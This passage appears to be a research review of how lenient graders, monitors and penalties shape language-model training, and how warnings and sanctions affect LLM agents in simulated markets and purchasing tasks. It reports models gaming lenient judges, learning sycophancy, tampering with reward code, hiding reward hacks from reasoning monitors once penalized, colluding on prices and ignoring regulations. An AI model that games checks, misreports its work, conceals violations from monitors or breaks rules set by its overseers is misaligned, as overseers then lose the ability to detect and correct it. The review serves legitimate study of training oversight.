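The judges' verdicts depended heavily on the agent's written account of its work. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing the selection of screenshots changed only 5–7%, no more than changed when the same judge was run twice. An agent could therefore pass by claiming success at the end, even if it had failed. This kind of leniency is dangerous in training because the policy writes the account and can learn to make it more convincing.

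Graders in other fields also tend to be lenient, with exceptions. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) compares five judges with human experts on 302 answers. Four were lenient, by 2% to 7% on average, and GPT-5.4 was slightly strict. Grok 4.3 had one of the smaller average errors only because large errors in both directions cancelled out, so its errors were closer to random than those of the other three lenient judges. Simple programs that compare an answer with a key usually err by being too strict. On one maths benchmark in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, such a program failed 10% of correct answers and passed no incorrect ones, whereas a language model failed 16% of correct answers and passed 34% of incorrect ones.

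### What the students of a lenient judge learn

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, directly tested what a policy learns from a lenient grader. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. With an accurate grader, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than half the time. Each run used 750 training questions and 120 updates, and a separate penalty kept the model close to its state before the run.

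The lenient judge was Qwen3.5, a 9-billion-parameter model, which accepted an answer if it put the probability that the answer was correct above 50%. The table compares students trained with this judge to students trained on the answer key, using about 750 new questions on the best-known subjects in PopQA, a collection of factual questions. An answer counts as right if either the key or a later check by a stronger model accepts it.

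| Student | Grader in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | answer key | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| Llama | lenient judge | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Qwen | answer key | 52% | 10% | 38% |
| Qwen | lenient judge | 62% | 31% | 7% |

Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 questions when trained with the lenient judge, against 11 with the answer key. It also gave slightly more right answers, so the additional errors do not indicate a loss of knowledge. Training with the lenient judge had led it to answer almost everything, and most of the extra answers were wrong. The extra right answers made up for part of the loss, so its score under the true reward was only two points lower (81.7 against 83.7 out of 100). Qwen, which was less able to answer the questions correctly, lost six points.

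The judge's error rates suggest why the students stopped abstaining. On the training questions, it accepted 49% of the untrained Llama model's wrong answers and rejected 13% of the right ones. If q is the chance of being right and these errors fall evenly across questions, answering pays when

0.87q + 0.49(1 − q) > 0.5

which holds whenever q is above about 3%. For Qwen, whose wrong answers the judge accepted 33% of the time, the threshold is about 30%. Both are far below the intended 50%. Generosity that cancels out between two answers does not cancel when the alternative is to abstain for a fixed reward, and this makes leniency costly even when a policy finds no trick to exploit.

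Yue and Vance also asked whether students learn to give the particular wrong answers that their judge accepts. They took the wrong answers each student had adopted during training and compared how often its own judge and three other judges accepted them. The student's own judge accepted them 34 percentage points more often on training questions and 3 points more often on new ones. About 9% of the effect therefore carried over to new questions, with a 95% interval from 4% to 14%. This figure pools both students and three levels of strictness. It is not a rate of wrong answers or a share of the rise from 11 to 18.

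The two results are consistent because the student memorises an accepted wrong answer for the one question where it works, whereas a readiness to answer helps on every question and so carries over to new ones. In a further test, the researchers built a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary formula. After students were trained with this grader, it accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers on the training questions but 35–36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

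More carries over when the student can recognise what the grader tends to accept. The share was 26% for wrong answers that all the judges tended to accept. It was 67% when the grader usually accepted wrong answers of five words or more, because the student can give an answer of that length to any question.

The penalty that kept students close to their starting point may have limited the damage. In two Llama runs without it, students trained with the lenient judge answered 39% of new questions from another dataset correctly, down from 75% before training. In another run without the penalty, the student answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

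### Agreeing with a patient who is wrong

Wong and colleagues built a medical task in which a correct diagnosis receives a reward of 1.0, agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion receives 0.5, and any other wrong answer receives 0. The patient's suggestion is right half the time. Qwen3-4B learned to agree with patients who were wrong, even though a correct diagnosis always receives the highest reward.

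The rewards help explain this. A model that always agrees gets 1.0 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75, without knowing any medicine. A model that ignores the suggestions would have to be right more than three quarters of the time to do better.

A more careful model would disagree only when it had reason to. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the patient is right, and c the chance that it can name the correct diagnosis if the patient is wrong. Agreeing earns p + 0.5(1 − p) on average and disagreeing earns c(1 − p), so disagreement pays only if

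c(1 − p) > 0.5 + 0.5p

A model that could always name the alternative (c = 1) should disagree only if the patient is at least two-thirds likely to be wrong. That threshold rises to about 77% at c = 0.8, and at c = 0.5 or below the model should never disagree. The half mark therefore favors agreement when the model is unsure of the diagnosis.

GRPO strengthens the incentive to agree with wrong patients for half marks. If only one response in a group agrees with a wrong patient and the others earn nothing, its half mark gives it the same advantage as a correct answer would. The untrained model also agreed with wrong patients some of the time, so training could reinforce this behaviour from the start.

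Wong and colleagues made the monitor flag answers more often, added easier questions and used a more capable judge. Easier questions increase c and flags reduce the reward for agreeing, so both make disagreement more worthwhile. Together, the three changes cut sycophantic answers by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the half mark, without affecting accuracy. Undoing any one of them made the result worse. The basic judge had already helped somewhat, but the basic probe had not.

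### Rubrics that reward agreement

The researchers deliberately included the half mark in the medical task. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for sources of sycophancy that developers might introduce by accident. They defined sycophancy as agreement that the situation doesn't justify, so confirming a true claim doesn't count.

Human graders rewarded sycophancy less than many people assume. In three datasets of human choices between two responses, graders chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But for false claims about moral and personal matters, it was 23.4 points in one dataset, which came from an open website where users vote on responses, and slightly negative in another.

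The researchers then studied model graders. From 3,602 values, they selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They asked a language model to write a scoring rubric for each value, without mentioning sycophancy. Some rubrics rewarded agreement outright, such as the one for social harmony, which favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric that prioritised its opposite.

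They trained Llama 3.2 3B under each rubric for 1,000 updates and tested it with a separate grader. Models trained to show the 20 values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites and 37.89% for a neutral rubric. The average difference between the values and their opposites was small, about 3 points, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It grew steadily, from 0.3 points after 10 updates to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, and had not levelled off by the end of training. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at 6 points.

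The selection of values matters to this result, because when the researchers picked 20 at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment shows that a kind-sounding rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often ordinary rubrics do. It also covers only one small model, which already agreed inappropriately more than a third of the time, so the rubrics mostly strengthened an existing tendency.

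### How far rewarded misbehaviour spreads

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid et al., 2024) suggests that rewarding sycophancy can lead to more serious behavior, such as reward tampering. The researchers trained a model on a series of tasks whose scoring it could game. The first rewarded agreeing with the user's politics, and later ones rewarded more serious tricks, such as altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did in 100,000. Training the model to stop gaming the early tasks made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

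The effect was real but rare. Because the series included altering a checklist, which is already close to tampering, the experiment doesn't show that flattery alone leads a model to rewrite its reward.

Later results are mixed. Wong and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned more broadly, and Jose and Stastny saw the same when they rewarded Llama for passing incorrect tests. Khursheed and colleagues found less spread. After they rewarded harmful answers to requests written as maths problems, gpt-oss-20b also gave harmful answers somewhat more often to requests rewritten as code, but barely more often to requests framed as a story, introduced with "Hypothetically" or written plainly. The result for plain requests is weaker evidence than the others because training penalized harmful answers to them.

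Some effects did spread to other tasks. The same training made gpt-oss-20b lie more on a separate honesty test, while models that had first learned a constitution hardly changed. In the coding experiment, rewarding hacks slightly increased the original model's hacking on short writing tasks. The constitution had a drawback in that experiment, because monitors caught a smaller share of the hacks by models that had learned it.

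One possible reason for the difference is how clearly training marks when misbehaviour is rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers in one recognisable format and penalised them in another, so the model could learn a simple rule about when to comply. The tasks in the series by Denison and colleagues had little in common except that gaming the score was rewarded, so a broader habit would have fitted all of them. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation. If it is right, a grader that overlooks many kinds of fault across many tasks would be more likely to teach a general disregard for rules than one that overlooks a single, easily recognised fault.

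## What strong or misplaced penalties do instead

The argument against harsher penalties, even where lenient grading rewards faults, is that a penalty acts on the flag rather than the violation itself. Flags become rarer when a policy commits fewer violations, but also when it attempts less or its violations become harder to see. A warning without a penalty adds no reward for attempting less or hiding violations, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the monitor fires.

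### The inaction trap

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so if training uses only penalties, it receives a reward of 0, the highest available. Any attempt that risks a penalty receives less on average. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

Researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In one version, the model lost reward for each step that Lean rejected and gained none for anything, even a finished proof. Its success rate fell to essentially zero on all three seeds. In three other versions, which had no penalties and rewarded valid steps or progress, the model kept proving theorems on every seed.

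The missing outcome reward may not be the whole explanation, because the penalty also punished rejected steps, which are a normal part of searching for a proof. When Li and Shi kept this penalty and added credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed, while the third reached perfect success. They report no run that adds only a reward for finished proofs.

Even an outcome reward gives no protection on problems that the policy never solves. Rewards within a group of rollouts then differ only by the penalty, so training favours the rollout with the fewest penalties, which may be the one that did the least. Yet the break-even inequality requires the largest penalties on exactly these problems.

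### When the monitor outweighs the task

Useless answers also appeared in the LeetCode task, where correct solutions did earn a reward. Wong and colleagues tried a graded penalty, which grows with the monitor's score as in *HACKTRACE*. At the highest weight, twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended in useless answers, typically short, valid programs with no attempt at a solution. In one run they examined, the monitor penalized the policy steadily for about 250 updates, and nearly all the responses it flagged were honest. Correct solutions and penalties then both fell to zero.

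A graded penalty lowers the reward for almost every response. At the highest weight, the average deduction was close to the reward for correctness from the start, so the monitor's score came to matter more than whether the code worked. Suppose 15 of 16 responses are honest failures that the monitor scores at 0.2, and one makes no attempt and scores 0. Each honest failure gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.2 × 6.0 = −0.7, while the empty answer keeps its 0.5 for compiling. GRPO then gives the empty answer an advantage of +3.87, the same as if it were the only response to solve the problem.

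False alarms therefore put a ceiling on useful penalties as well as raising the floor. In the notation of the break-even inequality, an honest attempt earns q − aF on average, where a is the share of honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flags. If an idle answer earns 0 and never triggers a flag, trying pays only when

F < q ÷ a

while deterring violations requires F > (1 − q) ÷ (d − a). Some fine satisfies both conditions only if q is greater than a ÷ d. The table applies this to the monitors in the LeetCode task, using their error rates before training and a fixed penalty for each flag. Penalties are multiples of the correctness reward, at a solve rate of 35%.

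| Monitor | Smallest penalty that deters overwriting | Largest penalty at which trying still pays | Solve rate below which no penalty does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, strict threshold | 5.3 | 44 | 6% |
| Probe, middle threshold | 1.6 | 3.6 | 19% |
| Probe, lenient threshold | 1.3 | 0.9 | 45% |
| Language model | 1.0 | 10 | 5% |

With the lenient probe, no fixed penalty both deters overwriting and leaves honest work worthwhile at this solve rate. The middle setting has a workable range of penalties at a 35% solve rate, but the untrained policy solved only about 20% of the problems, and at that rate the range shrinks to between 1.9 and 2.1. A developer who raises a penalty because light ones had no effect may have little room before it starts to discourage honest work.

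Collapses were much rarer than this arithmetic suggests. Wong and colleagues counted 12 degenerate runs among 670, all in the coding task, and two of those came from a reward for partly correct answers rather than from a monitor. One reason may be that an untrained coding model seldom submits an empty program, so training usually has none to reinforce. Deductions shared by a whole group also cancel out, as in *HACKTRACE*. Heavy penalties can lead to the inaction trap, particularly when slight suspicion triggers them, but severity alone does not make it inevitable.

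### Penalizing the admission

A penalty can also suppress evidence of a violation without stopping it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61% during training, so anyone tracking only the open discussion of shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. But features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

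The 61% drop is in words, and the number of openly acknowledged hacks probably fell much less. The reasoning mentioned 88.8% of hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. If total hacks rose by 26%, acknowledged hacks fell by only about 10%, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. This is a rough estimate because the 26% comes from features associated with hacking, not a count of hacks. Still, it suggests that much of the drop came from reasoning that mentioned the shortcut in fewer or milder words.

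Google also did a comparable run in which the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in the first run. It is weaker evidence about the hacking itself, which could have increased simply because shortcuts still earned reward. The run was small and not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

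The accident fits the theorem-proving result. When rejected proof steps were penalized, the policy stopped attempting proofs, and when talk of a shortcut was penalized, the talk declined. A penalty teaches a policy to avoid whatever triggers it, which is what the developer wanted only if the trigger is hard to separate from the violation.

Penalties can therefore produce concealment even when they target the right behaviour. If a violation gains 1 and is detected with probability d, a fine of F makes it worth 1 − dF on average. Lowering the chance of detection by 10 percentage points then adds 0.1F, which is 0.1 with a fine of 1, 1 with a fine of 10, and nothing with a warning. This is the best argument for leaving some flags out of the reward, since the violation continues but the developer can still see it.

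### Penalties that leave the agent working

Li and Shi reply that the collapse into inaction comes from how developers set up a penalty, and that penalties work well alongside other rewards. In their method, the agent earns reward for completing the task and for taking the compliant alternative, and loses reward for each forbidden action. A program uses fixed rules to detect both kinds of action, and the penalty applies to the tokens of the offending action. Training standardizes outcome rewards and action rewards separately.

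The test used TerminalBench, where an agent carries out tasks by typing shell commands, some of which can destroy files or databases. Qwen3-4B averaged 3.71 violations per episode with only an outcome reward and 0.66 with the penalty. Task success was similar, at 12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it, a difference well within the variation across five seeds. With the penalty, the agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, up from 4, so it had not become passive.

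Success was so low in both conditions that the experiment could hardly have detected harm to capable agents' performance. Simpler tasks in system administration and customer service address that gap. Their rules included reading a file before changing it and not repeating a request that someone has just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in almost every episode. With the full method, models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters followed the rules in nearly all episodes, and success remained high. The number of actions stayed about the same.

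Li and Shi draw four design rules from these experiments:

1. Penalize specific actions that a program can check, never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on a penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with credit for the compliant action, so that training pulls the policy towards something as well as away from something.
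4. Make sure the policy actually tries the compliant action early in training, and choose a target that is hard to game.

The third and fourth rules concern more than severity. In one task, an agent could change a protected file only after reading an access-control file and requesting permission. Otherwise the change appeared to succeed but did nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule, so it never received credit for doing so, and every method based on reward alone failed completely. Adding a single demonstration led to perfect success on new versions of the task. A heavier penalty could not have achieved this, because making the wrong action less likely does not show the policy the right one.

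The method can also fail. On a benchmark of airline customer service, Li and Shi applied general rules, such as confirming before making a call, that had little to do with whether the customer's request succeeded. Within a few updates, the agent stopped making the risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's policy, such as not modifying a basic-economy booking, prevented this collapse but did not improve on outcome rewards alone. Over 20 updates, the average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 with the policy rules and from 0.09 to 0.50 without any rules. A developer can thus follow the second rule and still cause this collapse if the task requires the penalized actions.

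The fourth rule's warning about targets that are easy to game rests on a comparison between a fixed program and a model that judged its own conduct. Both applied the same kind of penalty in a customer-service task that the agent initially always failed. The model caught every violation the program caught, but about 6% of its flags were wrong. Violations averaged 0.94 per episode under the model's judgment and 0.38 under the program, and only agents trained with the program ever completed the task. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the false flags and call the program decisive on every seed. Their figures don't support the claim about every seed, because success with the program averaged 0.33 across three seeds with a standard deviation of 0.47, so one run must account for most of it.

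These rules are a weaker answer to the concealment objection. Checking actions directly helps when a violation leaves a trace that the policy cannot alter, such as an edit to a test file. Many violations, including flattery and misleading explanations, leave no such trace, so detecting them requires judgment.

A larger fine increases a policy's gain from each reduction in detection, but the policy must also avoid detection more completely before violating is worthwhile. At q = 0.35 with no false alarms, violating is worthwhile at any detection rate below 65% if the fine is 1, but only below 6.5% if the fine is 10. A heavy fine is therefore safest when the monitor's detection rate cannot fall much, and most dangerous when a developer relies on it to make up for a weak monitor.

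Developers can also avoid penalizing the outputs in which a model might admit what it did. Google does this in its policy on written reasoning, and OpenAI does it in its confession training. Developers can still penalize the underlying action, although this may put indirect pressure on the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

Warnings don't guarantee openness either. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a prohibition with no penalty stopped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from acknowledging its hacks, but the model kept hacking because hacks were still rewarded.

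## Experiments that warn or sanction AI agents during a task

An AI agent's weights usually stay fixed during a task, unlike those of a policy in training, so the agent can learn about consequences only from text: its prompt, the record of earlier rounds, messages from other parties and its own notes. If the record shows that it broke a rule in round 9 and kept the profit, it may break the rule again in round 10. Deleting the record and the notes removes what it learned.

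The reinforcement claim doesn't apply here in its strict form, because profit in a simulated market is a number the model is prompted to maximise, and earning it doesn't change the model's weights. But these agents read their warnings, unlike the policies in the penalty experiments, so they are a better test of the expectation claim. However, a model already has expectations from training on a great deal of text about regulators, audits and fines, so its response to a first warning reflects that text rather than anything that has happened during the task.

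### A market with published sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, put language models in charge of two firms in a Cournot competition. In each round, both firms decide how much to make of two products, and each product's price falls as the firms make more of it. One firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. The firms can collude without communicating if each stops making the product that costs it more and leaves that market to the other.

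In the earlier study that they replicate, the price of a product is 100 minus half its total output. Under ordinary competition, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns $1,444 a round. If the firms divide the market, each makes 60 units of one product and earns $1,800, which is $356 more.

The researchers compared three regimes. In the first, the agents had no rules and maximised profit. In the second, the prompt contained a fixed notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output. The notice mentioned possible monitoring, but nothing happened to firms that ignored it. The third had a published system of sanctions, and in every round the prompt showed each firm's current standing, any penalties it had paid and how to recover.

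A simple program, not a language model, triggered the sanctions. It checked the public market data for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms producing similar quantities for several rounds, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. A firm's first violation brought a warning, which cost nothing. If the pattern continued, the firm paid a fine of 35% of the round's profit, rising to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination could lead to suspension, during which the firm produced nothing. Two rounds of improved behaviour earned a credit towards a lower penalty.

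At the lowest fine rate, a firm earning $1,800 pays $630, so dividing the market stops being worthwhile if it is fined in more than about 56% of rounds. At the highest rate, the threshold is 20%.

Each regime had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) by comparing each run with the competitive outcome. A run gets a 4 if, for example, one product makes up more than about 84% of a firm's output, compared with 64% under competition.

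| Measure | No rules | Written prohibition | Published sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

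The sanctions reduced collusion in all six pairings. The prohibition made little difference on average, but the results varied between pairings. When Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, and when GPT-5 Mini ran both, it rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each of these averages comes from only 15 runs.

Over the 90 runs with sanctions, the firms received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Fines came after warnings, so some firms kept breaking the rules after a warning, though they knew they could be penalized. It's impossible to tell from the totals how many firms did this, because one firm could be fined several times.

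The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because firms under sanctions also received regular feedback and specific advice to diversify, while firms under the prohibition did not. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have shown the effect of the information alone and directly tested warnings without consequences.

The outcome measure is also a problem, because two of the patterns that brought fines, concentration and specialisation, also determine the collusion grade. Firms could lower their grade by diversifying without competing harder. If each firm made 27.5 units of both products, it would earn about $1,512 a round, 5% more than under competition, and the run would get a grade of 0. The program might still detect that the firms' quantities were identical, but this would not affect the grade. Profits fell under the sanctions, which suggests more competition,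 but the fines may account for part of the fall.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) raises a more basic objection to such measures, that outcomes alone can't establish collusion because it depends on how firms would react to each other. In this market, a firm that has accepted the division could earn about $200 more in the next round by starting to sell the other firm's product. It might hold back because it expects retaliation, or it might never have tried. Sanctions could work differently in these two cases, which the grades don't distinguish.

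### Rules with nothing behind them

Other experiments also find that written rules have limited effects without enforcement. In *Learning to Behave*, Bojja and E (2026) had two Gemini 2.5 agents compete repeatedly in a market where one firm moves first and the other responds. They compared five regimes and found that statements of norms alone worked as *cheap talk*, game theory's term for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. A regime that combined norms with occasional enforcement, accompanied by explanations, did better, and the improvement carried over to a new market.

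The paper describes the improvements as "directional", which usually means that the differences were in the right direction but not statistically conclusive. There was also little room to improve, since the agents engaged in predatory behaviour only about 13% of the time without governance. The finding more relevant to empty warnings is that the agents' behaviour settled early and then persisted, and did not worsen in later rounds.

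Rules have some effect when an agent receives conflicting instructions. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, a report from the Aithos Foundation, describes simulated business tasks in which following an instruction would, in context, break European law. Adding the text of the law, an order to follow it and examples of the exact breaches to avoid raised average compliance from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%. Because the agents had been told both to obey the law and to do something illegal, the results mostly measure which instruction they follow, rather than how willing they are to break rules unprompted.

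The policies that Hu and colleagues trained also broke unenforced prohibitions, but they were rewarded for it in training. The agents in these experiments had no such training during the task, so an agent can evidently disregard a rule without first learning that nobody enforces it.

### When a stated fine weakens a rule

A written rule worked much better in a study of purchasing, until the researchers added a small fine. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a company chatbot that helps staff choose suppliers while watching costs. An employee asks which of five vendors should supply printer toner. Three charge $2,800 to $3,100 and lack an environmental certificate. The two certified vendors charge $5,200 and $5,800, deliver more slowly and have worse reviews. Without regulation, the models chose a certified vendor in at most 8% of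 trials.

The researchers then added a regulation on purchases above $1,000. The prompt said that the regulation required certified vendors, mentioned only that it existed, or mentioned it and said that following it was optional. The prompt also either left out penalties or described audits as "unlikely but possible" with a fine of $2,400, "possible" with a fine of $4,800, or "likely" with a fine of $7,200. The researchers ran 25 trials per model for each combination of wording and enforcement.

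Complying costs at least $2,400 more than choosing the cheapest vendor. The researchers assume that the three descriptions of audits correspond to chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, which gives expected fines of $480, $2,400 and $5,760. On these figures, breaking the rule makes financial sense in the first case, the two options are balanced in the second, and complying makes financial sense in the third. The table gives the average share of compliant choices across the twelve models.

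| Enforcement in the prompt | Expected fine | Certified vendors required | Regulation mentioned | Compliance optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | – | 98% | 70% | 15% |
| Small fine, audit unlikely | $480 | 84% | 45% | 34% |
| Medium fine, audit possible | $2,400 | 95% | 84% | 56% |
| Large fine, audit likely | $5,760 | 99% | 92% | 73% |

Compliance was almost complete when the requirement mentioned no penalties. Adding the small fine lowered it by about 14 percentage points, and the large fine brought it back to its original level. The requirement was therefore more effective with no stated consequence than with a weak one. Similarly, the false threat in the number-puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues discouraged cheating.

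The paper's introduction describes the reduction as substantial "across all models tested", but the results vary widely between models. Under the plain requirement, five models stayed at 100% after the small fine was added: GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, MiniMax M2.7 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Two Google models account for about two thirds of the average fall. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%, and both returned to 100% under the large fine.

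Softer wording made more models sensitive to the fine. When the prompt only mentioned the regulation, the small fine cut compliance from 93% to 40% in Kimi K2.5, from 71% to 20% in DeepSeek V3.2 and from 60% to 8% in Grok. GPT-OSS stayed at 96%. Average compliance over all twelve combinations of wording and enforcement ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models. Developers' descriptions of their training methods did not predict a model's average compliance.

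### Does a fine turn a duty into a price?

Okamoto and colleagues conclude that stating a fine turns a duty into a price, citing a well-known study in which late pick-ups at day-care centres rose after the centres introduced a fine. A model told only that "certified vendors are required" treats the requirement as settled, but when the fine is also stated, the model compares it with the saving from using an uncertified vendor.

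The results for optional compliance fit this reading. The wording had already removed the duty, so a fine had nothing to displace, and even the small fine raised compliance from 15% to 34%. The recovery under larger fines also fits, since a high enough price deters buyers.

But the researchers never stated a fine without also describing the chance of an audit. They paired the small fine with the information that being caught was unlikely, which by itself could suggest that the authorities don't take the rule seriously. If so, the news of weak enforcement weakened the rule, and the amount of the fine mattered little. Testing the $2,400 fine without audit odds, and unlikely audits without a fine, would separate the two explanations.

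The experiment also tested whether commercial language matters by changing the name of the penalty. With the medium fine, Gemini complied in 64% of trials when the prompt called it a "fine" and in 28% when it was a "charge", as expected if commercial wording makes a penalty seem like a price. However, compliance was 60% for "surcharge", which is just as commercial, and 48% for "penalty", which sounds more like a punishment. With 25 trials per word, much of this variation could be chance.

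News about enforcement elsewhere had a larger effect. In these trials, the prompt mentioned the regulation and the small fine, and the employee also described what had happened at another office of the same company. When the employee said that office had paid a $4,800 fine for a similar purchase, average compliance rose from 45% to 80%. When the employee said it had bought from an uncertified vendor, escaped an audit and saved money, compliance fell to 30%. The models evidently responded to news about whether violations have consequences. This supports the weak-enforcement reading, but other explanations are possible because the news also changed the apparent size of the fine and, in the second case, offered an example to copy.

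The evidence suggests that describing a small, unlikely fine can make some models less compliant than stating the requirement alone. It is still unclear whether they treat the fine as the price of breaking the rule or treat the rule as unenforced.

The study also included a small test of warnings. After a chatbot had recommended an uncertified vendor, the employee sometimes replied that the regulation required certification and asked it to reconsider. With the small fine in the prompt, this correction changed the recommendation in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. When the employee instead asked more tentatively whether the regulation didn't require certified vendors, the effect ranged from none in Grok to a complete reversal in Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small. Neither reply carried a penalty, so a warning without one can work the first time an agent receives it. The conversation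 ended there, so the test did not measure the effect of repeated warnings, and the employee's wish to comply may have mattered as much as the warning.

### Logging, asking and blocking

A supervisor can also intervene before a violation happens. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three kinds of oversight in a market where two language models repeatedly set prices. The overseer could record a price without interfering, ask the agent once to revise it, or veto it. The request to revise is closest to a warning, while a veto prevents the agent from profiting from the price it chose.

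Across the three models, vetoes reduced above-competitive pricing about twice as much as requests did (by 0.89 against 0.46 on the study's index). But the best intervention differed by model:

- Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive level.
- Requests moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past that level.
- GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under every intervention.

The agents' private notes suggest why. GPT-5.4 mini treated the regulator's limit as a hard constraint and set its prices just under it, while DeepSeek aimed to exceed it. Claude described the lower price as its own discovery about the market. If these notes reflect how the agents chose prices, even a consistently enforced limit may teach an agent only where the limit is. However, Anto and Vazquez found that neither the notes nor the public explanations reliably revealed an agent's strategy.

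An overseer can also undo a violation. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, language-model agents fish from a shared stock that recovers only if they limit their catch. One greedy outsider emptied the stock within two or three rounds, despite social pressure from the others. When a majority vote could immediately return the offender's catch to the stock, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Ejecting the outsider or delaying the return worked less well.

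Returning the catch resembles cancelling the reward for a detected violation, but it also repairs the damage, even if the offender never changes its behaviour. The recovery of the stock therefore doesn't show that the outsider learned anything. Ejection removes the offender but doesn't replace the fish already taken. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, restrained the outsider partly through conversation, so words without sanctions had some effect there too.

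### Do empty warnings make agents bolder?

These experiments show agents disregarding prohibitions, norms or social pressure, often from early on. None shows agents becoming more willing to break rules as they receive more warnings without consequences.

Each experiment lacks something needed to show whether agents grow bolder when warnings have no consequences. In the Cournot market, firms that continued after a warning could be fined, and the written prohibition never responded to what a firm did. The purchasing conversations lasted at most two turns. The fish stock collapsed before repeated appeals could become less effective, and the greedy agent was an adversary from the start. Bojja and E come closest to evidence against growing boldness, since their agents' behaviour stayed stable, but those agents received a general statement of norms rather than a warning after a violation. Requests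 to revise a price could have been repeated often enough to show a change, but the reported results compare interventions overall and don't track responses from one request to the next.

The remark about the office that escaped an audit provides the closest support for the expectation claim. Models complied less when they learned that another office's violation had gone unpunished. This doesn't show that they would discount future warnings, because nobody had warned that office.

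A suitable experiment would give an agent the same opportunity to gain from a violation over many rounds. In one condition, nothing would follow a violation. In another, every violation would bring a warning but no penalty. The agent would be growing bolder if its violations became more frequent after successive warnings and increased faster than in the condition without warnings. The comparison is needed because the increase might come only from the agent continuing the pattern in its own record. An agent that ignored warnings from the start would show the same trend in both conditions.

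Because the model's weights are fixed, researchers could write the history themselves and give two copies of the same model a record of the same ten profitable violations. Only one record would include an empty warning after each violation. If the copy with the empty warnings then responded less to a new warning on a different task, that would directly support the expectation claim. A third record, in which fines followed the warnings, would show whether real consequences make a new warning more effective.

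Such an experiment would need far more than the 25 trials per condition in the purchasing study. With compliance around 50%, 25 trials per condition are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 400. The experiment should also test agents that keep notes between tasks, as the firms in the Cournot market did between rounds. A note that warnings never lead to fines would remain after the record of those warnings was gone, and could affect how the agent responds to a warning that was meant seriously.

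## Laboratory experiments on people and animals

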